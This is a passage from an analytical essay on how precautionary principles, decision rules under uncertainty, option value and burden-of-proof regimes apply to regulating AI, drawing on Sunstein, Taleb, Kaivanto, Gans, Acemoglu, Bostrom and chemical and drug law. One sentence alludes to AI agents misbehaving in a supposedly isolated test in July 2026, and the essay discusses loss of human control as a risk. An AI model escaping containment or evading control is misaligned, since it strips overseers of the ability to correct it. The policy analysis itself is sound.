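The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to do this by requiring precaution to be proportional, which means it must be consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle a regulator uses to justify a precaution must not also rule out that precaution. Efficiency means that, among the options that pass, she should prefer the one that gives up the least. Suppose her version of the principle rules out any option that could lose 50 or more. It rules out all three options, so she has to abandon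 it as inconsistent. If she sets the limit at 500, it rules out only permission. Staging and forbidding both pass, and efficiency favours staging because it gives up 30 points of benefit from a benign model instead of 100. At a limit of 200, only staging passes. A critic could call her choice of limit arbitrary, but no limit would leave forbidding as the only option.

Stephen Gardiner's reply, *A core precautionary principle* (2006), limits regulators' use of maximin to cases that meet three conditions taken from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the options she rejects. Gardiner imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, few people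 would risk being shot for an extra $50.

These conditions favour staging over permitting much more clearly than they favour forbidding over staging. By staging instead of permitting, the regulator gives up at most 30 points in the original table and avoids a loss of 1000. By forbidding instead of staging, she gives up 70 points to avoid a loss of 50, and it is hard to say she cares little about 70 points. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture our intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and that a handful of practices from navigation, which can't be ranked from weak to strong, reflect them better. That may be right, but a regulator can still use the three conditions to check whether maximin is reasonable in her case.

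### Which threats count

Every reply so far requires someone to decide which possibilities get a column in the table. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, it is also enough to condemn it. He suggested that, for all anyone knows, God severely punishes people who form beliefs in order to avoid future harms. Less fancifully, the model a regulator holds back might have found the flaw in a nuclear warning system that later starts a war. Anyone can add such a column against any option, with any score, so if the regulator admits them all, whoever adds the last one can determine what maximin recommends.

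Gardiner requires that the outcomes be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. For a biological attack, that might mean that specialists can describe each step between the model and the victims and have some evidence that each is feasible. The same threshold has to apply to claimed benefits, so a developer who says that the model will be needed in the next pandemic must describe how it would help and why existing tools could not do the same.

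The threshold does require a probability judgment, since anyone who calls a threat implausible has made a rough estimate of its probability. But a rough estimate is far easier to make than a percentage. Many writers would go further and ignore every risk below a fixed probability. Kaivanto thinks this is a mistake, because how small a risk must be before it can be ignored depends on how bad the consequences of being wrong would be. Price's rule that a bigger possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a risk seriously supports this view.

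### Sunstein's limited defence of maximin

According to Farber, Sunstein has proposed several versions of a precautionary principle for catastrophes. Under the mildest, regulators need only take account of very unlikely catastrophes. The next adds a margin of safety, which works like an insurance premium and whose size depends on its price. Under the strictest, regulators would in some cases identify the worst scenario and try to eliminate it.

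In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend eliminating it anyway. In another, very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones. In the last, nobody can assign probabilities at all. Sunstein (2024) defends maximin under that last condition against economists' objections.

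Some critics say that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, which the regulator doesn't have in these cases. He concedes that it can work when she knows a range. If she knew that the chance of a model being hazardous was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, permitting the model would be the better choice at every figure in that range, yet maximin would still require her to forbid it.

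Others, following the economist Milton Friedman, deny that uncertainty without probabilities exists, because people's choices reveal the odds they have in mind. On the first table, a regulator who forbids the model behaves as if the chance of a hazard were above 58 percent. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. The reply is fair, but Friedman's method is still useful, because a regulator who is startled to learn that her decision fits only a probability above 58 percent has reason to reconsider it.

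Sunstein gives more weight to the objection that this kind of uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually set at least rough bounds. He also worries about cost. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious hazards that are up to 90 percent likely. If it spends a great deal to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to occur.

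He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule is not extremely costly. He would reject it for a technology whose best outcome is a $2 billion annual gain and whose worst is a $10 million loss. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where there is a real chance of catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, as with artificial intelligence. But he also tells regulators to consider the best cases, which "may promise miracles". His argument defends strong precaution, but in most realistic cases it will support limits on how a model is released more readily than a ban.

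### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a stricter rule for a narrower class of cases. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe, and those who propose it bear the burden of proof. The rule applies only to what Taleb and colleagues call ruin, meaning total failure from which a system cannot recover. For local, recoverable harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

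Ruin differs from other losses because nobody is left to recover from it or to enjoy the gains from earlier risks. Suppose a society takes a series of risks, each with a 1 in 1000 chance of destroying it. Any one of them may look acceptable, but the society's chance of surviving is about 90 percent after a hundred and about 37 percent after a thousand. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving a thousand risks, it would have to keep each below about 1 in 100,000.

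The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk. If people learned enough from each step to halve the danger of the next, an endless series that began with a risk of 1 in 1000 would have a total risk of no more than 1 in 500. The argument is therefore strongest against technologies that people can't learn from without being destroyed.

The New England Complex Systems Institute, where two of the paper's five writers work, puts the claim in terms of cost. According to NECSI's *Precautionary Principle*, even large and probable benefits don't outweigh a small chance of an infinite cost. Replace −1000 with minus infinity in the regulator's table, and permission is the worst option for every *p* above zero. But suppose that forbidding the model also has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, because the model would have stopped a pandemic. The averages for permitting and forbidding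 are then both minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them. The regulator could choose whichever option has the smaller chance of ruin, but then she needs probabilities again. (Kaivanto rejects infinite costs for a related reason, that a person who holds them cannot make any trade-offs.)

Which dangers count as ruin is also a factual matter. Taleb and colleagues applied their argument to genetically modified crops. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objected that their scenario ignores biological constraints by requiring modified genes to spread until the whole world eats one crop, which a disease then destroys. Sunstein likewise says that modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples of where to use maximin. For AI, the ruin argument applies to the possibility of extinction or a permanent loss of human control, if that possibility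 passes the plausibility threshold, but not to fraud or most cyberattacks, however much damage they do.

### Zones for stopping, monitoring and allowing

The rules so far do not account for evidence that the regulator may be able to collect. Kaivanto includes it by using signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before acting on it. A test gives each product a score. Hazardous products tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off will stop some harmless products and let through some hazardous ones. The best cut-off depends on how well the test separates the groups and how serious each kind of mistake is.

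With harmless scores centred on 0, and both groups spread evenly around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, Kaivanto's formula comes to:

cut-off = d/2 + ln(R)/d

Here d is the distance between the two averages, so a better test has a larger d. R is the expected cost of wrongly stopping a product divided by the expected cost of wrongly allowing one, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If the regulator can only permit or forbid a model, the first table gives a cost of 100 for wrongly forbidding a benign one and 1000 for wrongly permitting a hazardous one. If the chance of a hazard is 1 in 6, the expected cost is about 83 for forbidding and 167 for permitting, so R is one half. With a good test (d = 2), the cut-off is about 0.65. The regulator stops 91 percent of hazardous models and 26 percent of harmless ones, and her decision depends heavily on the test result. With a very poor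 test (d = 0.2), the cut-off is about −3.4. More than 99.9 percent of harmless models score above that, so she stops practically every model whatever the test shows. If the chance of a hazard is 1 in 21, R is 2, and with the same poor test she permits practically every model.

This gives Kaivanto three zones. When R is small enough, the regulator should stop the product without waiting for better science, which is how he interprets the weak precautionary principle. When R is large enough, she should allow it without waiting, which is how he interprets the weak form of the "innovation principle", a proposal from European industry that regulators always consider how their rules affect innovation. In between, she should wait and monitor. A better test widens the middle zone. If people trust no test, there is no middle zone, and Kaivanto expects them to split into those who want everything allowed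 and those who want everything stopped, depending on which mistake they think is worse.

The model also shows the problem with waiting for statistical significance. Scientists conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, whatever the stakes. A regulator who followed this convention with the poor test would catch only about 7 percent of hazardous models. Kaivanto describes precaution as a patch for this mismatch between scientific custom and the needs of policy.

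Regulatory sandboxes fit the middle zone well. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision, for a short time and on a small scale, so a mistaken permission can do only limited damage while both sides learn. By 2024 there were 142 open worldwide, most of them for purposes other than AI. Yet Kaivanto thinks his model does not justify sandboxes for the general-purpose AI models that worry the regulator most. To use his model, the regulator must list the possible uses and how bad each mistake would be, and for general-purpose AI the list has no end. Nordström calls this structural uncertainty, in which even the boundaries of the decision are unclear.

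The model is also limited because R includes the probability that the product is hazardous, so a regulator who has no idea of that probability can't calculate R. Kaivanto also expects opposing interest groups to dispute the costs. The regulator can still try a range of values for R and see whether they all fall in the same zone, much as she did with *p*.

### One release or all of them

All these rules require the regulator to know which decision she is making. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this is often unclear for AI. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, such as someone who controls nuclear weapons starting a war. An accumulative risk builds up gradually. For example, many AI systems in finance, politics and the armed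 forces could weaken institutions that depend on each other until an ordinary shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes.

Suppose precaution begins when the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 percent, and each new release adds 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who considers releases one at a time will permit all of them, because none reaches the threshold alone. If she considers the next twenty together, the chance is about 2 percent and she should act. The principle does not specify which set of choices she should consider. Vredenburgh shows that the problem affects decisive risks too, since each slightly more capable model may add a little to the total.

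The problem is worst for rules that have a trigger. If the regulator compares average scores and the benefits and harms of each release add up, she gets the same answer whether she judges one release or twenty. But accumulative harms don't add up this way. The twentieth system may do more damage than the first because the other nineteen have already weakened the institutions it strains, and a regulator who scores each system alone will miss this under any rule. She could set a limit on the total risk and count each release against it, though that requires an estimate for each. Vredenburgh recommends testing the resilience of the whole system, as central banks have done with stress tests since the financial crisis. Such tests don't require her to know which release will cause the trouble.

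She doubts that politicians will choose to look at the whole set, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change. Some philosophers expect a serious accident to rally support for a ban more effectively than argument could. Vredenburgh objects that an official who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims as a mere means. If officials don't intend such an accident, people have to rely on luck for one that is bad enough to change their minds but small enough to survive.

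## Waiting, learning and irreversible steps

A regulator can delay a technology and learn more about it before deciding, instead of relying on a survivable accident for information. Whether the delay is wise depends on whether she will learn anything during it and which of her choices she could later reverse.

### Option value

Suppose an AI model is worth 100 to society if it is benign and −1000 if it is hazardous, and has a 5 percent chance of being hazardous. Releasing it is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45 on average. Forbidding it is worth 0, so a regulator who must make a final decision today should release it.

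Now suppose that a six-month study would show for certain whether the model is hazardous, and that the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 points to 90. If she waits, she gets 90 if the model is benign and 0 if it is hazardous, because she would forbid a hazardous model. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, which is 40.5 more than releasing the model now. This difference is the option value of waiting. It exists because a release can't be undone, and waiting lets her learn the result before she decides.

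The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about irreparable environmental damage in 1974, and Claude Henry made it the same year. According to the summary in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), someone who expects to receive information should take stronger measures against irreversible risks than someone who doesn't. The argument doesn't assume risk aversion, since the regulator in the example only compares averages. But the information has to arrive while she waits, and she has to be willing to act on it, because a study is no use to her if she would release the model whatever it found.

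### The same odds in three situations

The best decision can change even when the chance of a hazard stays the same. Consider three situations in which that chance is 20 percent, but which differ in how people find out about the hazard and whether they can undo adoption.

| Situation | Proceed now | Pause first | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A study reveals the hazard, and nobody can undo adoption | −120 | 72 | 0 |
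| (b) Only building reveals the hazard, and nobody can undo it | −120 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Only building reveals the hazard, and people can stop at a loss of 50 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Situation (a) is a case of missing knowledge, since the model is finished and testers can find its dangers. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1000 = −120, and studying it first is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. The choice hardly depends on the 20 percent figure, because studying first beats immediate release whenever the chance of a hazard is above about 1 percent, and it beats forbidding release unless the hazard is certain. Even under maximin, studying first is no worse than forbidding, because both have a worst outcome of 0.

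An imperfect study could also be worthwhile. If it missed one hazardous model in ten, it would still be worth 72 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 1000 = 52. It would be worse than a simple ban only if it missed more than about a third of hazardous models.

The other two situations involve path uncertainty, because nobody has built the system yet. Suppose that building it can't be undone, perhaps because the developer intends to let anyone download it. Building is worth −120, as before. A pause is worth 0, because when it ends the regulator faces the same odds as when it began. Her best option is to forbid the project or keep pausing it, which has the same effect.

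If the developer builds the system in stages on its own servers, however, the regulator can order it to stop when a hazard appears. Stopping costs 50, for the wasted investment and whatever harm has occurred by then. Building is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, while a pause is still worth 0 and still teaches her nothing. A permissive default is better here, provided that the power to stop is real. (Maximin would forbid the project anyway, to avoid the loss of 50.)

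So anyone who proposes a pause should say what people will learn or do during it. If researchers could use a pause to find a safer design, and so cut the chance of a hazard from 20 to 5 percent, then even an irreversible project would be worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1000 = 35.5 after the pause. This gain comes from changing the design rather than learning more about the original risk, and it would not happen if the researchers stopped work too.

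### When expecting to learn justifies less caution

In the argument for option value, today's decision either rules out later choices or keeps them open. But many hazards build up gradually. The workers in the solvent factory absorb a little each day, and the damage depends on the total. Gollier and colleagues ask how the prospect of better science should affect exposure in such cases.

They imagine two societies that consume the same useful but possibly toxic substance and hold the same beliefs about it. One expects no new evidence. In the other, scientists will report on the substance's toxicity before people decide how much to consume in the second period. They ask which society should consume less in the first period.

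A society that expects a report on a substance's risks can put off cutting back on it, since it will soon know whether that is necessary. This is the "learn then act" strategy. But waiting increases the later risk, because the substance may turn out to be harmful when it is already in people's bodies. That is a reason to cut back at once, the "act then learn" strategy that the precautionary principle recommends.

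Which reason is stronger depends on two features of people's preferences. Absolute risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, as economists use the term, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues prove that, in their model, the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if prudence exceeds twice absolute risk aversion.

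The condition is easier to grasp for a standard family of preferences with a single parameter, γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At consumption level x, absolute risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x. Prudence is more than twice as large when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. This means that doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of her next dollar by less than half. Many economic models assume a γ of 1 or more. Above 1 the result reverses, and a society that expects good science soon should consume *more* of the substance in the meantime.

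Gollier and colleagues call their condition restrictive but plausible, which seems fair. They found essentially the same result whether or not the damage is irreversible, so irreversibility isn't the only possible reason for caution. But the society in their model starts with probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. A regulator without probabilities can use the theory to see what her decision depends on, but not to work out a level of exposure.

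### How people learn whether AI is harmful

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about how this learning happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning comes with time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer continuing damage that grows with the technology's power.

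Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, because they also count lesser misuses. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Under these assumptions, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year.

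If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The wait is long, even though a better technology would normally be a reason to hurry, because a permanent loss is worth far more when it grows almost as fast as the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, a loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year forever is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its first year's amount, while one that grows by 3.8 percent is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500 times. For the sector with the most to lose, getting stuck at the outset would mean losing about 340 years of current output in the slower case and about 2,050 in the faster one.

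The result therefore depends on the damage being permanent and hardly shrinking with discounting. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage would be smaller than what a sector gains from the new technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. In their calculation, delay also loses little at first, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, and people learn as much by waiting as they would by adopting. They call this last assumption a simplification, but a reasonable one, since people may recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

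Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, keeps the uncertainty but instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to how widely people use AI. He calls this learning by doing, and calls the alternative lab learning.

Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that it does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, a regulator should permit AI only when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. At 30 percent, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, and if people can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. Adoption is worthwhile on balance, and it remains so until the chance of harm reaches about 39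 percent. (Gans's manuscript prints a formula that would put the limit at 61 percent, but his own expression for the expected value gives 39.)

If people can't withdraw it, the answer depends on where they start. At a 20 percent chance of harm, a regulator who could learn nothing would allow full adoption. One who learns by doing should begin at about 69 percent, to limit the damage she may be stuck with. At 27 percent, the regulator who could learn nothing would forbid AI, but the one who learns by doing should allow about 45 percent. Gans's general results, compared with a world in which nobody learns, are these:

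| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is someone who already thinks that adoption is worthwhile on average.

The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans says laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials because a substance behaves much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A trial might show that AI makes exams harder to mark and demotivates students, but miss the new ways of learning that appear after several years. A trial might also find no harm from a social media algorithm that later changes how people behave.

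His argument is therefore strong for the harms he has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can suffer and then reduce. It doesn't apply to a catastrophe such as extinction, because the regulator receives her 0.63 in the second period, which would never come. Regulators also learn little from adopting a technology if the danger appears only in a more capable successor.

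Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. They also recommend some regulation even if learning comes only with time, because companies bear only part of the damage they risk and so adopt too quickly. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption by every company, but it couldn't change which ones adopt first, and the first may be those that put the public at most risk. They propose instead that low-damage sectors choose freely and the others be kept out until a fixed date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it divides the economy by sector and involves no supervised trials.

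### When waiting costs lives

Acemoglu and Lensman count the output lost to delay, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the lives lost. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today would want someone to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that without it they would live another 40 years on average. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone, and that after a successful one, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years.

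If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when the risk of annihilation is below 97 percent. The limit is this high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. By his basic formula, very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If research cuts it by 1 percent of its current level each year, people should launch at once, because waiting gains them so little. They should wait about eight months if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and about two and a half years if it cuts the risk by 50 percent. At 90 percent they should wait a little over one year, because research soon removes most of the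 risk.

The formula is sensitive to how many people die during the wait. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which for the whole world would mean about 200 million deaths annually. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of humanity. The second figure is lower because most people are young and will die decades from now. With 0.76 percent in the formula, the best delay for the 10 percent case grows from eight months to roughly a decade, while his 1 percent case doesn't change.

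He still finds that delays should usually be modest after accounting for discounting, a better quality of life after success and a dislike of risk. More importantly, he adds that safety research may speed up once the system exists, because researchers can then examine it in confinement. He expects the quickest gains in the first weeks or months, good ones for about another year, and much slower ones after that. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment.

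This resembles situation (c), in which people learn only by building. It works only if the builders can examine the finished system without losing control of it, since otherwise building and launching are the same step. That is a substantial assumption, given what OpenAI's agents did in a supposedly isolated test in July 2026. His argument that regulators should settle on a policy instead of a launch date is stronger. He models a series of safety tests and finds that people do better if they launch early when the tests go well and late when they don't.

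Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would favour much longer delays, for the same reason that it lowered Barnett's break-even figure. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that the calculation had almost no relevance for policy. The reply was that the calculation might be one part of a fuller moral view. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the 97 percent figure is not a recommendation.

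### The Collingridge dilemma

Gans and Bostrom expect the best information to come late, after people have built something or begun to use it. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is also hardest to control at that stage. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, other technologies depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

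The cost of stopping, 50 in the earlier figures, rises over time. With a 20 percent chance of a hazard, building is worth 80 − 0.2 × the cost of stopping, so it is better than forbidding only while stopping costs less than 400. In the first month, stopping means closing a test with a few hundred customers. Three years later, hospitals may have dismissed the staff whose work the system does. If the hazard appears only then, a project that looked reversible at the start has become practically irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after it became clear that students were learning less.

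The regulator can respond to the dilemma by getting evidence sooner and by slowing the rise in the cost of stopping. Reports from early users can bring evidence sooner. To keep the cost of stopping down, she can ask a hospital to keep its old procedures working during a trial so that it can return to them. Collingridge himself recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be mistaken.

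Gans adds that switching away from a harmful design requires a usable alternative. Competition and scientific rewards concentrate research on a few designs, so when one of them proves harmful, the alternatives may be years behind. He cites research on nuclear power, where military requirements determined the early choice of reactor at the expense of safety and efficiency. He proposes that governments fund AI designs that companies currently neglect, even if one design dominates the market.

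Waiting doesn't necessarily make control harder in every respect. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says he thinks an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. Seeing the danger now requires extrapolation, but if progress is gradual, people will later be able to point to what existing systems do. Collingridge's dilemma is about how hard a technology is to change, and Ord's point is about political will, so both could be right. A government might become willing to act just as the technology becomes hardest to change.

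### Whether rules are harder to undo than technologies

Rules, like technologies, can be hard to reverse. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said that "regulation invites path dependency". He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but he thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology's economics to govern it. AI companies might, for example, become something like utilities or Standard Oil.

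Ball's main example is open-source AI. He worries about companies worth $50 trillion, and thinks models anyone can run may be the best protection against them. A law written to stop AI from escaping human control might restrict such models, and so create the concentration of power he fears more. The companies that benefited would then be rich enough to defend the law. Ball concludes that governments should take small steps they are unlikely to regret. He opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after newer models impressed him.

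This is an option-value argument that treats the law, rather than the technology, as the step that is hard to reverse. But Ball also admits that open-source AI may turn out to be terrible. In that case, a permissive default also closes off a choice, and it is harder to undo than a law that a legislature can repeal, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. His argument works better against detailed rules for systems that companies run on their own servers, where the government can still intervene later.

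*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) explains why bad laws last. Companies reorganise around a new statute, and people who make a living from compliance have a reason to defend it. Rules also spread from large markets to smaller ones. A California rule on furniture flammability became in effect a national standard, and put potentially toxic flame retardants into homes across the country before people understood the health risks. The two kinds of lock-in can combine, as they did here, since repealing the rule wouldn't have removed the chemicals from furniture people already owned.

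Dickinson and Frazier give examples of laws that lasted too long, but no figures on how often this happens, so it is hard to say how much weight the worry deserves in general. The earlier examples show how likely a permanent ban would have to be to justify immediate release. At a 5 percent chance of a hazard, releasing the model now was worth 45 and studying it first was worth 85.5, so studying first would still be better unless the chance of the pause becoming a permanent ban were above about 47 percent. At a 20 percent chance of a hazard, immediate release was worth −120, so no risk of a permanent ban could make it the better choice.

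The same check applies to a permissive default that relies on stopping later. Building in stages was worth 70 if the regulator could always stop at a loss of 50. If an attempt to stop could fail and bring the full loss of 1000, building would be worth less than forbidding once the chance of failure passed about 37 percent. For a downloadable model, the chance of failure is close to 100 percent. For a model on the developer's servers, it depends on security and the developer's cooperation, which the regulator can inspect beforehand.

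### Sunset clauses

A government that fears its rules will become hard to change can add a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier say that this shifts the burden of proof to the rule's supporters, who must show that it has reduced the risk. If legislators do nothing, the law lapses and the technology returns to a permissive default, whereas an ordinary statute would stay in force.

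An expiry date would help prevent one of the dangers that Bostrom describes, a short pause that turns into a permanent ban. That can happen without anyone wanting it, because each time the pause is due to end, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors. An expiry date forces them to make a decision and defend it.

But a pause with a fixed end date may expire before the evidence arrives. A two-year pause is long enough for a study that takes 18 months. If the study takes five years, the pause ends when legislators know no more than they did when they passed it, and the technology proceeds because time has run out. No end date helps when only building the technology can reveal the hazard, because legislators will learn nothing during the pause, however long it lasts. Where tests can reveal the hazard, legislators could instead make the pause end when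 testers report, with a final date in case they never do.

Dickinson and Frazier propose using two other tools alongside the sunset clause. A sunrise clause delays a law until conditions are met, for example until the agency has staff who can evaluate the safety documents that companies must submit. A retrospective review requires someone to check later whether the law worked, using measures specified in the law. Dickinson and Frazier don't discuss that a sunrise clause lets the technology spread under a permissive default while the agency recruits, or that a legislature that wanted to avoid regulating could leave the agency without money.

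They doubt that American politicians will pass such laws, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. They would mostly rely on the courts, which can apply existing rules on defamation, defective products and negligence to AI case by case. Judges would then learn from real injuries instead of having to guess about future ones. This has the same strength and limit as Gans's learning by doing. It works when a chatbot libels someone, but a court can't act until there is a plaintiff, and the worst accidents might leave no court to hear the case.

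## How regulatory regimes assign the burden of proof

When nobody can estimate a hazard, legislators can decide in advance who must prove what instead of leaving the question to the courts. They have done this for medicines, chemicals, crops and workplaces. Five of the resulting regimes differ in what triggers a review, who must produce the evidence, how much evidence is enough, what happens if nobody proves anything, and how someone can reopen a decision.

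### Medicines in the United States

A 1938 law required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them start selling it if the agency did not object in time. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then, a company has had to prove that a new drug is both safe and effective, and may not sell it until the FDA approves it. The law counts a drug as new unless experts generally recognise it as safe and effective for its intended use, so an old substance with a new purpose also needs a review.

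To prove that a drug works, a company needs "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, including trials on people. For safety, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". The default is restrictive, because the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous. It needs only to have "insufficient information" to tell whether the drug is safe, a provision that an appeals court quoted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* (1970).

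The FDA can withdraw an approval when new evidence counts against a drug. Congress also applied the 1962 effectiveness requirement to drugs already on sale. A 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case involved drugs containing citrus bioflavonoids, which companies sold to stop bleeding from fragile capillaries. One expert panel judged this use "not proved", another found no proof that the products worked for any medical purpose, and the FDA moved to withdraw its approvals. The manufacturer offered no controlled studies. The agency did not need to show that the drugs had hurt anyone.

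### Chemicals in the United States and Europe

American chemicals law originally allowed chemicals by default. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before production, but had to submit only the test results it already had, and often it had none. Production could then begin unless the agency acted.

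Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as originally written, the EPA could demand tests only by issuing a formal rule, and only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large quantities of it were reaching people or the environment. For a chemical that was not reaching them in large quantities, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests. To restrict a chemical, it had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Since the EPA could not defend most of its ban on a substance that doctors had known for decades to be deadly, it had little hope of restricting a chemical whose dangers were unknown.

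Since Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the United States has had a restrictive default for new chemicals and a permissive one for those already in use. The EPA must make a finding on every new chemical before anyone can produce it, and if the agency has too little information, it must restrict the chemical until it has more. If the agency misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but production still cannot begin. The agency can also order tests more easily, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. Chemicals already in use stay on the market while the agency works through a list of priorities, and it still has to establish that they are dangerous.

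The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, covers both old and new chemicals. Under its slogan "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each dossier is complete and later examines some of them in detail, but the company doesn't have to persuade any official that the substance is safe. Although the company supplies the data, an authority that wants to restrict the substance must show an unacceptable risk, so in most cases the substance stays unrestricted if the evidence is inconclusive.

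The default reverses for a list of especially worrying substances, including some that cause cancer. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission. An applicant must show that it can adequately control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. These permissions come up for review after a fixed period, and companies must update their registrations when they learn something new.

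### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

In the European Union, genetically modified crops are reviewed because of how they are produced, whether or not anyone has identified a danger. The company must supply safety studies, a method for detecting the crop and a plan for monitoring it. The European Food Safety Authority then assesses whether the product would have adverse effects on human health, animal health or the environment. National governments vote on the application, and if neither side has the required majority, the European Commission decides. An authorisation for food or feed lasts ten years, after which the company must reapply.

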